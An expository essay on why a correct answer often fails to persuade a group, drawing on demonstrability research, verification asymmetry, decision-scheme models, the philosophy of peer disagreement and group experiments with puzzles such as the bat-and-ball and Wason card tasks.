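# Why a correct answer often fails to persuade a group when it is hard to check

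## Finding an answer and checking one

People who work on a problem together can settle on a wrong answer even though one of them had the right one before the discussion began. Psychologists mostly study this under the name *demonstrability*, the degree to which a member with the correct answer can show the others that it is correct. An answer given without an argument often persuades hardly anybody, while a good argument for a provable answer often persuades most of the people who hear it. Groups sometimes waste their best member's knowledge, and whether they do depends a good deal on how hard the answer is to check.

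Suppose four people each write down an answer to the same problem before discussing it. One is right (the correct member), and the other three (the wrong members) have all written the same wrong answer. The correct member then reads out her answer. To know that she is right, the wrong members need something they can check, the ability to check it, and enough doubt about their own answer to bother. Her confidence isn't enough, since they may be just as confident, and a majority vote would favor the wrong answer. These requirements are much harder to meet for some problems than for others, even among short puzzles that look alike.

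### Three problems

> A bat and a ball together cost $1.10. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost?

The ball costs 5 cents. If *x* is its price in dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The tempting answer is 10 cents. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* describes an experiment suggesting that most people who give this answer simply subtract $1.00 from $1.10. A mistake like this, which comes to mind quickly and feels right to most people, is an *intuitive wrong answer*.

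A group member who answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem can check "5 cents" without algebra. If the ball costs 5 cents, the bat costs $1.05, so together they cost $1.10 and differ by a dollar, as the problem requires. Her own answer fails the same test, because a 10-cent ball and a bat that costs a dollar more add up to $1.20. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, called catching the error "tantamount to solving the problem", because nearly everyone who avoids answering 10 cents answers 5.

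> **The married and the unmarried.** Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "there is no way to tell".

The correct answer is yes, although the intuitive answer is that there is no way to tell, because the puzzle doesn't include Anne's marital status. The proof has two cases. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Either way, a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

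Now suppose the correct member says only "yes". The others can't check this answer by substituting it back into the problem. The natural way to test a claim that somebody is doing something is to ask who, but the correct member can't say, because it is either Jack or Anne and nobody in the group knows which. A wrong member who gets that reply might understandably think she is right. To check the "yes" alone, she would have to solve the puzzle herself, but once she hears the two cases, she only has to follow two short steps.

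> **The four cards.** Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. Somebody claims that if one of these cards has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the claim is true?

This puzzle comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, and the answer is E and 7. Only a card that pairs a vowel with an odd number can break the rule. The E might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K can't break the rule because its letter is a consonant, and the 4 can't because its number is even. Common wrong answers are E alone, and E with 4.

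"E and 7" gives a listener more to check than "yes" does. She can ask of each card whether anything on its hidden side could break the rule. But that procedure is also how to solve the problem, and someone who knew to use it would probably have found the answer on her own. If she asks instead which cards could *fit* the rule, the 4 looks useful, because a vowel on its back would agree with the rule, and the 7 looks irrelevant. Checking this way leads her to the wrong answer a second time.

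### Verification asymmetry

A problem's *verification asymmetry* is the difference between the effort of finding an answer, *F*, and the effort of checking one that somebody offers, *C*. The phrase comes from work on artificial intelligence, where Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) has been widely read. It starts from tasks that are far easier to verify than to solve, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in but very little time to check. Factoring is an extreme case. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the pair is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

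Checking an answer can also take as much work as finding it, or more. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

For the group of four, the difficulty of checking an answer (*C*) matters more than the gap between it and the difficulty of finding one (*F*). The bat-and-ball problem is only slightly harder to solve than to check, since the algebra takes one line and the check takes two sums, but a member who got it wrong can still check the correct answer in seconds. *C* also depends on what the correct member shows the others. In the marriage puzzle, *C* is about equal to *F* if she gives only the answer, and far below *F* if she also gives the cases.

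How hard an answer is to check also depends on preparation. Wei points out that a little work in advance can make checking much faster. For example, anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance. In an experiment on groups, only the psychologist has the key, so three of the four people at the table may have no quick way to test an answer that the psychologist can score in a second.

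Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one, so a correct answer may not persuade a group once someone states it. The intuition that checking is easier has a respectable source in the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Very roughly, NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P contains the ones it can solve quickly. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally states the question as whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Most people who work on the problem believe the answer is no, which would mean that some solutions are easier to check than to find.

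John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people infer too much from P ≠ NP. By definition, NP contains only problems for which checking is easy, so P ≠ NP could at most support the claim that checking is easier than finding *among problems where checking is easy*. Wentworth calls this "rather a less impressive claim". He also gives a counterexample. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever, but no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary program halts.

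One reader replied to the post that generating usually means finding a solution to a given problem, whereas in the halting example it means making up any object with a certain property. This distinction seems decisive for groups, because the members of our group all face the same question and cannot make up their own.

Another reader objected that the program's author has offered no proof that it halts. In complexity theory, to verify is to check a proof, and a checker who gets no proof, or one too hard to follow, can reject the answer. A different commenter made a similar point with a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. If the pile is only barely tall enough, the checker can ask for a taller one instead of measuring it. This works for people who are delegating work and will accept any satisfactory product. It works less well for the group of four, because their question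 has only one right answer and they can't ask for another that is easier to check. A member who is wrong can and should ask for a clearer argument, but if she doesn't get one and rejects the right answer, the group is left with the wrong one.

The most technical reply is that checking an answer can never be harder than finding it, provided the checker may choose what counts as a proof. She can always ignore what she has received, run the procedure for finding the answer herself, and compare. This is correct, but checking this way is difficult for a member who is wrong, because she has already run her own procedure and got 10 cents.

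Wentworth disagreed, answering that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that the hard cases are those where someone may be trying to fool the checker. His critic granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but held that it is usually easy to confirm a hole once somebody points to it. Similarly, the four often argue by pointing out specific errors. If one of them says, "Your bat and ball come to $1.20," anybody can confirm it.

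A later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), applies the dispute to ordinary purchases. Wentworth thinks most of the goods in his house are bad in ways that he would have paid to avoid but didn't notice, because he didn't know what to look at. In the discussion under the post, he said that when shopping for a refrigerator, even a purported mathematical proof that one model suited him best wouldn't help, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof starts from the right ones. A commenter suggested that making something can be easier than checking it because the maker stays within what she understands, while the checker has to deal with whatever other people give her. A group member who has the wrong answer is in a similar position to the checker when she hears an unfamiliar argument.

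### Why a wrong member stays put

When a member with the right answer has spoken and a member with a wrong one keeps their answer, there are at least three possible explanations, which are easy to confuse.

The answer may be too hard for a listener to check. She might hear that the answer to the marriage puzzle is "yes" and honestly try to see why, but never think to consider separately the cases where Anne is married and where Anne is unmarried. Or she might hear both cases explained and lose track of the argument.

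She may not check the answer even when checking is easy. Two sums would show that 10 cents is wrong, but it feels right, two other people have said it, and it does not occur to her to check.

The wrong member may instead check her answer badly. She might repeat the subtraction that misled her and get 10 cents again. Or she might add a 10-cent ball to a one-dollar bat, get $1.10, and stop before testing whether the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. With the cards, she might look for agreement with the rule instead of violations. This is perhaps the most awkward case for the correct member, because the wrong member now believes she has verified her answer.

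All three look the same from outside, because the person says 10 cents both before and after. Meyer and Frederick (2023) partly distinguished them by giving people hints about the bat and ball. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), they call "careless" those who correct themselves on learning that 10 is wrong, and "hopeless" those who are "unable or unwilling to compute the correct response" even then. The careless could have checked their answer but hadn't. But "unable or unwilling" includes both people who find the check too hard and people who won't make it. A simpler argument may help the first group, but it won't help people who aren't listening.

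A reader of Wentworth's first post drew much the same distinction about juries. Wentworth had taken juries' unreliability as evidence that ordinary people often cannot verify a sound objection when a lawyer makes it. The reader replied that jurors may never have learned the criteria they are supposed to apply, may know them but decide on some other basis, or may try to apply them and fail. The reader argued that only the third possibility would support Wentworth's point.

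### Demonstrability

Psychologists had terms for part of this long before AI researchers did. In 1980 Patrick Laughlin divided group tasks into two kinds. An *intellective task* has an answer that someone can show to be correct within a system the members accept. *Basic Concepts in Group Problem Solving* (Laughlin, 2011) lists mathematical, logical, scientific and verbal systems, with examples including algebra problems, analogies and vocabulary. In a *judgmental task*, the group has no such demonstration available when it decides, so the members can only try to agree.

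A judgmental task may still have a true answer. In a jury trial, the defendant either did it or did not, but Levine and Smith (2013) observe in *Group Cognition* that the evidence and discussion often don't allow anyone to demonstrate which. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree, with most tasks somewhere in the middle. Some tasks contain both kinds of question. In one of Laughlin's, members try to guess a rule about playing cards from examples that do and don't conform to it. A member can demonstrate whether a proposed rule conflicts with the cards already on the table, but not which of several surviving rules the group should try next.

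In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out what it takes for a correct answer to be demonstrable. Levine and Smith give four conditions, which come to this:

1. The members agree on a verbal or mathematical system for getting the answer.
2. They have enough information to deduce the answer within that system.
3. At least one member knows the correct answer, and is able and motivated to demonstrate it to the others.
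4. The others are able to recognise a correct answer when somebody presents it.

The listener has to recognize a correct answer, and the speaker needs the motive and skill to demonstrate it. Both have to agree on a system, and that agreement can easily be missing. Some people read the card rule as running in both directions, so that an even number also requires a vowel. On that reading, any of the four cards could break the rule, so the right answer is to turn them all. A correct member who argues for E and 7 won't persuade someone who reads the rule this way until they notice that they disagree about what "if" means.

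The condition about information also depends on what the listener believes, as the marriage puzzle shows. The group has enough information to solve the puzzle, but a member who wrongly answers "there is no way to tell" believes it doesn't. She therefore thinks no answer can be demonstrated and, from her point of view, has some reason not to wait for a demonstration.

The list requires both speaker and listener to be able, but only the speaker to be motivated. A member with the wrong answer who could follow the two sums but never does them would satisfy all four conditions and still say 10 cents. Levine and Smith add that demonstrability depends on the members' abilities and motivations as well as on the task. In the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), Nate Meikle, a business professor who has revisited the concept,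 says he might want the right answer but want even more to please his boss.

Demonstrability and verification asymmetry are therefore different, though they often go together. The sum of two 900-digit numbers is highly demonstrable to four patient people who can add, but checking it takes almost as much work as finding it. The marriage puzzle has a two-step proof, but that doesn't help the group if the correct member guessed "yes" and cannot supply the proof. Laughlin and Ellis's conditions also don't specify how many correct members a group needs. One is enough on some problems, a pattern called "truth wins", while two are needed on others, such as vocabulary questions.

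## What theory predicts when members cannot check well

If one correct member is always enough, a group's chances depend only on whether it has one. Let *p* be the chance that a person working alone solves the problem, and suppose the members' chances are independent of one another. One person fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* members fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In every other case somebody at the table has the answer, and the group succeeds with probability

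> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one person in five can solve the problem, a group of four should solve it 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59), even if working together doesn't improve anyone's thinking.

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used the formula to test the popular explanation that groups do better because their members interact. Shaw had proposed this some twenty years earlier, after giving three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four and finding that the groups did much better. Lorge and Solomon asked how much of that advantage came simply from each group having four chances of containing a solver. On a puzzle about ferrying three jealous husbands and their wives across a river, 3 of the 21 individuals succeeded, so the formula predicts that 46% of groups would. Three of the five groups (60%) did. For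 the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs, the formula predicts 33%, and 40% of groups succeeded. With only five groups, gaps of that size could easily be chance. The formula failed on the third puzzle, about missionaries and cannibals. No individual solved it, so the formula predicts that no group would, but three groups did.

Lorge and Solomon looked only for groups that beat the formula, because they did not anticipate "an unable majority preventing an able minority" from solving the problem. Their test could not have detected that failure, which is the one that matters here.

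A group can also do better than the formula predicts. In Lorge and Solomon's second model, a puzzle has two stages, and a member who can do only the first can solve it together with a member who can do only the second. Suppose 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and the rest neither. A group of four then has a 48% chance of containing someone who can solve the whole puzzle, but a 61% chance of solving it together. Lorge and Solomon picked these percentages to come close to Shaw's result, so the close fit isn't evidence that her groups worked this way. But because members may be able to combine their abilities like this, the formula should be used only as a benchmark on problems with several steps. On a problem like the bat and ball, where a person either sees the answer or doesn't, it gives the best a group can do by recognizing what its members already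 know. Hoppe, in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, used the model as a baseline for judging whether interaction helps, and it works equally well for judging whether interaction hurts.

### How many correct members a group needs

A *social decision scheme* is a rule that turns the members' initial answers into the group's answer. The formula assumes the most favorable scheme, truth wins. Under truth-supported wins, a correct member needs at least one other member who also had the answer. Under majority rule, at least three members of a group of four must have had it. The table applies all three schemes to groups of four when *p* = 0.2.

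| Correct members at the start | Share of groups | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 41.0% | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 15.4% | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | 2.6% | right | right | right |
| 4 | 0.2% | right | right | right |
| **Groups that end up right** | | **59%** | **18%** | **3%** |

Members know the same amount in every column. Most of the difference between columns comes from the second row, the two fifths of groups with only one correct member. Majority rule does worse than an individual answering alone, because most people get a hard problem wrong. The table slightly understates how well majority rule does, since two correct members might win a vote if the other two chose different wrong answers. However, an intuitive wrong answer tends to attract everyone who misses the right one.

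A group that needs two correct members is right exactly when its second-best member is right, so researchers can look for this truth-supported pattern by ranking the members. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* used this method to study groups guessing a rule from examples. In the first experiment, groups recognized correct rules only about as well as their second-best members. In the second, with more time, they matched their best members. The scheme a group follows apparently isn't fixed by the group, or even by the type of problem.

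### Listeners who are sometimes convinced

It may be more realistic to let success depend on how well the others recognize a correct answer. Suppose a group has one correct member, who never gives up her answer, and three wrong ones. After she speaks, each wrong member converts with probability *q*, and the group adopts an answer that gets three votes of four. She therefore has to win over at least two of the three, and does so with probability

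> 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

The group succeeds in 10% of cases if *q* is 0.2, 43% if *q* is 0.45, and 97% if *q* is 0.9. Voting makes the group more likely to succeed than a single listener if each listener has a better than even chance of seeing the point, and less likely if that chance is below even. A modest change in how easy the answer is to check can therefore make a large difference to the group's chance of success.

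This is only an illustration, and it assumes the three listeners decide independently. In a real discussion, the second person to be convinced has just watched the first change their mind. If all three always responded the same way, the group would succeed as often as a single listener does, in 20%, 45% and 90% of cases. This would help the correct member when her argument is hard to check and hurt her slightly when it is easy to check. The listeners might also hold one another back, for instance if each is half convinced but waits for someone else to say so first.

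The same assumptions cover groups that start with more than one correct member. If *p* is again 0.2 and correct members never switch, 13%, 31% and 58% of all groups end up right for the three values of *q*. The model becomes majority rule at *q* = 0 and truth wins at *q* = 1. At about *q* = 0.28 it gives 18%, the same as truth-supported wins, although it doesn't require two correct members. An experimenter therefore can't distinguish the two models from the overall success rate alone. She also needs the results for groups that began with one correct member, which always fail under truth-supported wins but succeed about a fifth of the time in this model at that value of *q*.

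### When refusing to switch is reasonable

*q* can be low even when listeners are willing to change their minds. Suppose a member gives her own answer an 80% chance of being right and a rival answer 20%, and ignores all others. If the rival answer passes her check, how far she should revise those chances depends on how often right and wrong answers pass that check.

Suppose right answers pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 10%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rival is right is the chance that it is right and passes, divided by the chance that it passes at all:

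> (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

She should switch. Now suppose she struggles to follow the argument, so that right answers pass her check 60% of the time and wrong ones 50%. The same calculation gives 0.12 / 0.52, or about a 23% chance that the rival answer is right. Although she has checked it in good faith and found nothing wrong, she is still right to keep her own answer.

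She starts at odds of four to one against the rival answer. A pass multiplies the rival's odds by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 9 for the good check and 1.2 for the poor one. Only a ratio above 4 should change her mind. A check that every right answer passes is not enough if half the wrong ones pass too, because the ratio is then 2 and the rival's probability reaches only 33%. "That sounds logical" is probably a check of this kind. Substituting 5 cents back into the bat-and-ball problem is much better, because almost no wrong answer passes. She can also test her own answer. If the rival has passed the good check and her answer fails it, and the two results are independent, the rival's probability rises to 95%.

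She may, however, have been wrong to start at 80%. Someone who is 95% sure of an intuitive wrong answer will give the rival answer only a 32% chance of being right, even after it passes the good check. She would be updating correctly from a bad starting point. Perhaps learning that someone else at the table got a different answer should have lowered her confidence before she checked anything.

### Two diners and a bill

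Philosophers have argued at length about how people should respond when someone who is equally good at judging the evidence disagrees with them. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines friends dividing a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this together for years. They usually agree, and when they don't, each is right as often as the other. Neither is more tired tonight or has had more wine. They are *epistemic peers*, people with the same evidence who are equally good at judging it. Christensen thinks each should treat the two figures as about equally likely, a position philosophers call conciliation or, in one version, the Equal Weight View.

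Christensen's best argument is that, before the bill arrived, each diner would have had to say that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be wrong. Each also knew that in a disagreement she would have some convincing-looking arithmetic of her own in mind, so having it when they do disagree gives her no new evidence. Christensen compares this to two watches of the same make that are ten minutes apart, where I have no reason to trust one more because it is on my wrist.

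If the listener in the Bayesian example took this advice, she would start at 50% instead of 20%. The good check would then raise her confidence in the rival answer to 90%, and the poor one would raise it to 55%. She would switch after a good check with or without conciliation, but after a poor check she would switch only if she had conciliated.

It does not require her to take every answer seriously. Suppose the friend announces that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen agrees that the first diner can keep her answer of $43, because she can rely on a common-sense check that goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic, and her friend evidently hasn't made it. In his view, her confidence alone would not be enough. The member who can say "your bat and ball come to $1.20" is in much the same position.

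Thomas Kelly rejects the symmetry. In work that Christensen discusses, he holds that disagreement threatens my belief only if those who disagree have good reasons that I failed to appreciate. If the numbers support $43, the diner who got that answer may keep it, and only her friend has to revise. Kelly later defended a more moderate position, the Total Evidence View, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). On this view, what someone should believe depends on all her evidence, including the original evidence and a peer's disagreement.

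Christensen replies that Kelly's earlier argument would work just as well if 17 expert calculators had all got $45. Yet an ordinary diner who ignored them would be grossly irrational, even if she happened to be right. He also describes a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people bungle such calculations. He says she must have the dose checked, even if she is among the 1% who don't.

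This seems right about what a person can responsibly do, and it exposes a practical problem with Kelly's rule. In the group of four, the member who reasoned well may stand firm, but the three who said 10 cents also think they reasoned well. Conciliation has a different problem. The correct member faces three people who agree with each other, so if she gives each person's answer equal weight, she should change her view the most, and in the wrong direction. Their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, though. Seventeen experts who calculate separately are unlikely to make the same slip, but three people who all subtracted $1.00 from $1.10 made a single shared mistake, so their votes are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Still, she can discount their agreement only if she suspects how they got their answer.

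Kelly gives another case against splitting the difference, in which two peers, whom Christensen names Right and Wrong, look at evidence that supports a claim to degree 0.2. Right believes the claim to degree 0.2 and Wrong to degree 0.8. Kelly objects that if both move to 0.5, it no longer counts for anything that Right read the evidence properly. Christensen answers in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that the disagreement is only one piece of evidence. Right has dealt properly with all of her evidence and may reasonably end at 0.5. Wrong is still at fault after moving to 0.5, because he misread the original evidence and hasn't corrected that. On this view, a group member who moves halfway toward the correct member has taken the disagreement into account but still hasn't corrected their own mistake about the problem.

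Christensen considers a diner who does the sum for a bill on paper, checks it, repeats it on a calculator in several ways, and gets $43 every time. Her friend reports being just as careful but getting $45. Most people feel that the first diner can stay confident after this much checking. Critics of conciliation take this to show that she may use her own reasoning about the bill to dismiss her friend's answer, since nothing else suggests that the friend is unreliable.

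Christensen thinks the diner has a better reason. When two people do sums in their heads and disagree, an ordinary slip explains the disagreement, and either could have made it. Careful checking practically rules out ordinary slips, which leaves strange explanations: one of them is joking, lying or only pretending to check. The diner can rule out most of these for herself but not for her friend. She could have reasoned this way before she saw the bill, so she isn't assuming that $43 is correct.

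The value of rechecking therefore depends on whether it could have caught the mistake, and repeating the subtraction that gave 10 cents could not. Philosophers have not settled whether a person should revise her belief when she has evidence that she made a mistake. According to *more hope for conciliationism*, she seems to ignore her original evidence if she revises it, and seems to ignore the evidence of her mistake if she doesn't.

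### Influence as a weighted average

The arguments so far treat persuasion as a single step, but in a discussion people shift a little, hear that others have shifted, and shift again. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo studied this process in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (2017). They used a model that Friedkin had developed with Johnsen, which *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) describes in full.

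An opinion in the model is a number. For the group of four, let it be a member's confidence in the correct answer, from 0 to 1. Every member *i* has one unit of influence to hand out, and gives a share *wᵢⱼ* to each member *j*, keeping *wᵢᵢ* for herself. In each round *k* her opinion *xᵢ* changes by the rule

> *xᵢ*(*k* + 1) = *aᵢ* Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* *xⱼ*(*k*) + (1 − *aᵢ*) *xᵢ*(0), where *aᵢ* = 1 − *wᵢᵢ*

Each member takes a weighted average of everyone's current opinion, including her own. She then moves from her *original* opinion toward that average by a fraction equal to the total weight she gives to other people. A member who gives all the weight to herself never changes her opinion, while one who gives herself none adopts the weighted average of the others' opinions. Most people are in between, and because their original opinions keep influencing them, the group can disagree permanently.

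In an invented example, one of four members starts with a confidence of 1 in the correct answer and the other three start at 0. In each round, a member's new confidence is half her starting confidence plus half a weighted average of the group's current confidence. In that average, she gives herself half the weight and divides the rest equally among the others. After one round the correct member is at 0.75 and the others are at 0.08. They eventually settle at 0.70 and 0.10, so she has become less sure of the right answer while the others have hardly moved toward it.

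Now suppose the three wrong members each give her 0.8 of their weight, keep 0.1 and split the last 0.1 between the other two, while she keeps all of hers. They settle at 0.88 confidence in the correct answer. But if the confident member they trust this much has the wrong answer, and the correct member is one of the three who defer, she ends up with 0.11 confidence in her own answer. The rule has no term for whether an opinion is true. A good argument can help only by changing the weights, for instance by making listeners less attached to their own answers and more willing to follow the speaker.

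In this model, the correct answer therefore fails to prevail when members give weight to the wrong people, or when people who are wrong put too much weight on their own opinions. In *The Dynamics of Opinion* (Medina, 2017), the university's account of the research, Friedkin says that people who know a subject well are hard to sway, while those who don't can be swayed by someone who merely seems authoritative, and "charisma or authority position may outweigh expertise". Bullo adds that some people don't understand the method that leads to the truth, or don't believe in it. The model takes this difficulty with checking as given. Its weights have to be chosen, and that choice largely determines the outcome.

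*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that the model, unlike many models of opinion, has support from experiments on small and medium-sized groups. But some of the main data concern questions without a right answer. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo had 30 small groups discuss 15 dilemmas each. For each dilemma, members decided how confident they would need to be to choose a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. Such data can show whether influence develops as the theory predicts, but not whether correct answers prevail. In the experiment, members who had swayed the group on earlier issues tended to become more closed to influence on later ones. If nothing disturbs this process, the theory usually predicts that one member will come to dominate, whether or not that person is good at the task. The 2017 paper turned to issues that have what Friedkin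 calls "a communicable method for obtaining a true opinion".

Friedkin and Bullo's group later collected data on questions with known answers. Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks*, gave 31 teams of four the same 45 trivia questions. Members answered each question alone, discussed it, agreed on a team answer, and then saw the correct one. After every five questions, each member divided 100 chips among all four members, including herself, to show who had influenced her answers. By the end, more accurate members tended to receive more chips from their teammates (correlation 0.35). So did members who gave themselves more chips, the study's measure of confidence (correlation 0.22). Less accurate members were also worse at recognizing the experts.

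A correlation of 0.35 is weak enough that a correct answer can still often lose. These teams also saw the correct answer after every question, which most groups do not, so members could learn whom to trust even when they could not check an answer themselves. A group with one problem and no answer key has to judge the argument or go by how confident the speaker sounds.

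## Experiments in which groups discuss a problem with a provable answer

When members can prove an answer to one another, one correct member is often enough to persuade the whole group. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, tested this with mathematics problems and found that the rule that best described their groups was "truth wins", meaning that a group adopts the correct answer if any member has it. They also proposed that the easier an answer is to demonstrate, the fewer correct members a group needs at the start. Their conditions for demonstrability include ability, motivation and enough time for the correct member to demonstrate the answer. A lack of time may explain some of the weaker results below.

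In most of these experiments, people answer a problem alone, discuss it until they agree, and sometimes answer alone again. Their first answers show which groups had a member with the correct answer, so researchers can count how often the group adopted it.

### The four cards

Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, used Wason's four-card puzzle. Only 9% of people working alone chose the right two cards, compared with 75% of groups. At that rate, even a group of six has only a 43% chance of including someone who can solve the puzzle alone. Groups therefore can't have improved only by adopting a correct member's answer, and some seem to have worked out the answer together. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, list two later experiments with smaller gains, from 9% of individuals to 50% of groups in one and from 20% to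 63% in the other, which took place in Japan. They also cite a study in which even experts on the psychology of reasoning underestimated how much discussion helps with this puzzle.

Lone correct members fared worse in a much larger collection of discussions. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2023) contains 500 online chats about the four cards, nearly all among paid crowd workers, in groups of about three. Participants each chose their cards, chatted for a few minutes and chose again, with a one-dollar bonus for the right answer. The share of correct answers rose from 11% before the chat to 33% after it. But when just one participant had been right beforehand, that person convinced at least one other in only 35% of those chats. In 4% of all the chats, the group talked a correct participant out of the right answer.

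Moshman and Geil's groups had the same proof available, so the people and the setting probably explain the difference. The online participants typed messages averaging fewer than nine words. They didn't have to agree, so anyone still unconvinced could keep their answer and finish. In 18 pilot chats among volunteers from a university psychology department, who wrote more messages, correct answers rose from 19% to 57%. Some of the lone correct members may also have guessed, since participants only had to click on cards, not give a reason.

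In 44% of the online groups where somebody ended up with the right answer, nobody had started with it. Karadzhov and colleagues labeled every message and found that these groups used a larger share of their messages to give reasons than groups that started with a correct member (44% against 38%), and a smaller share to propose solutions (30% against 36%). Their members also asked each other slightly more questions. A group in which nobody knows the answer naturally has more to work out, so these differences don't show that groups should argue more and propose less.

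### One correct member against a unanimous group

The marriage puzzle makes it easier to see whether one person can persuade the rest, because nearly everyone who misses the answer gives the same wrong one. In the third experiment of *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave it to 98 students at the University of Neuchâtel. The students answered alone, justified their answers and rated their confidence, and then 25 groups of three to five discussed the puzzle until they agreed. The share of students with the correct answer rose from 22% to 63%. All eleven analysed groups with at least one correct member adopted the correct answer. In five of them, one person persuaded others who had all given the same wrong answer. Three more groups found the correct answer although every member had started with the wrong one,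 "cannot be determined".

Trouche and colleagues analyzed only 22 of the 25 groups. They dropped two groups because one student in each had answered "yes" without a proper justification. In the third group they dropped, a member had found the right answer but the group rejected it. Its members understood that the logic pointed to "yes", but argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everybody, since a widower or somebody in a civil union might not clearly be either. Dropping this group is defensible, because its members followed the proof and objected to a premise. But a reader who wants to know how often a correct answer prevails might prefer to count it, which makes the result 11 out of 12.

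With the unjustified answers removed, the result applies only to correct answers backed by good reasons. That makes sense for a test of whether good arguments persuade, since somebody who says "yes" for no good reason has no argument to offer. But ordinary groups also include lucky guessers, whose correct answers are probably less likely to persuade the group.

Correct answers also spread in much larger groups. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) reports an experiment at a science fair in 11 French cities, with 1,958 visitors in groups of 22 to 212. Each group sat in a grid of chairs and saw one problem on a screen. People thought in silence for five minutes and then talked to their immediate neighbors, at most eight people, writing down their current answer every minute. The share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84% on the marriage puzzle, and from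 41% to 91% on a version of the bat and ball problem with a baguette and a candy.

Before the discussion, a majority vote would have given the right answer in only two of the 13 groups that had one of these two puzzles, but afterwards it would have done so in all 13. In every group with the marriage puzzle, at least 75% of people ended up with the right answer, although no more than 17% had started with it. A crowd this size, unlike a group of four, almost certainly contains several people who know the answer. But they were scattered around the room, and nearly everybody near them was wrong. The answer had to spread from neighbor to neighbor, with newly convinced people convincing others.

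### A right answer that is easy to add up and hard to defend

In their fourth experiment, Trouche and colleagues gave 151 French ten-year-olds three arithmetic problems, each with an intuitive wrong answer.

> **The birds.** Three birds take 30 minutes to circle a mountain. How long do four birds take? (30 minutes; the intuitive answer is 40.)
>
> **The books.** Julie's favorite book is the 33rd from the left on her shelf and the 44th from the right. How many books are on the shelf? (76; the intuitive answer is 77.)
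>
> **The stamp.** A collector buys a stamp for €60 and sells it for €70, then buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much does he make? (€20; the intuitive answer is €10.)

Some children got variants with the same structure. The children answered alone, and then each group of four or five discussed two of the three problems.

| | Correct alone | Correct after discussion | Groups with a correct member that adopted the answer |
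|---|---|---|---|
| The birds | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| The books | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| The stamp | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

Working alone, more children solved the stamp problem than either of the other two, yet a child with the correct answer was least likely to persuade the group on that problem. The answer isn't hard to check, because the collector pays out €140 and takes in €160, which leaves him €20. The children who got it right generally had the right reasons too, so guessing doesn't explain why they failed to persuade others.

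The correct answer seems to fail to persuade because the wrong one also comes with an argument that sounds like a proof. In that argument, the collector makes €10 on the first sale, loses €10 by buying back for €80 a stamp he had sold for €70, and makes €10 on the last sale, which leaves him with €10. The mistake is to count the second purchase as a loss, when it is the start of a new deal that earns its own €10. A child who has added everything up correctly can show that the total is €20 but may not see this mistake. Trouche and colleagues suggest that this is why correct children struggled to contradict a confident classmate. They cite evidence that the wrong argument depends on there being only one object. When undergraduates read a version with two different objects, the share who gave the intuitive wrong answer fell from 46% to 12%. Adult pairs also had trouble with the original problem,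 which involved a horse, in a 1967 experiment by Johnson and Torcivia.

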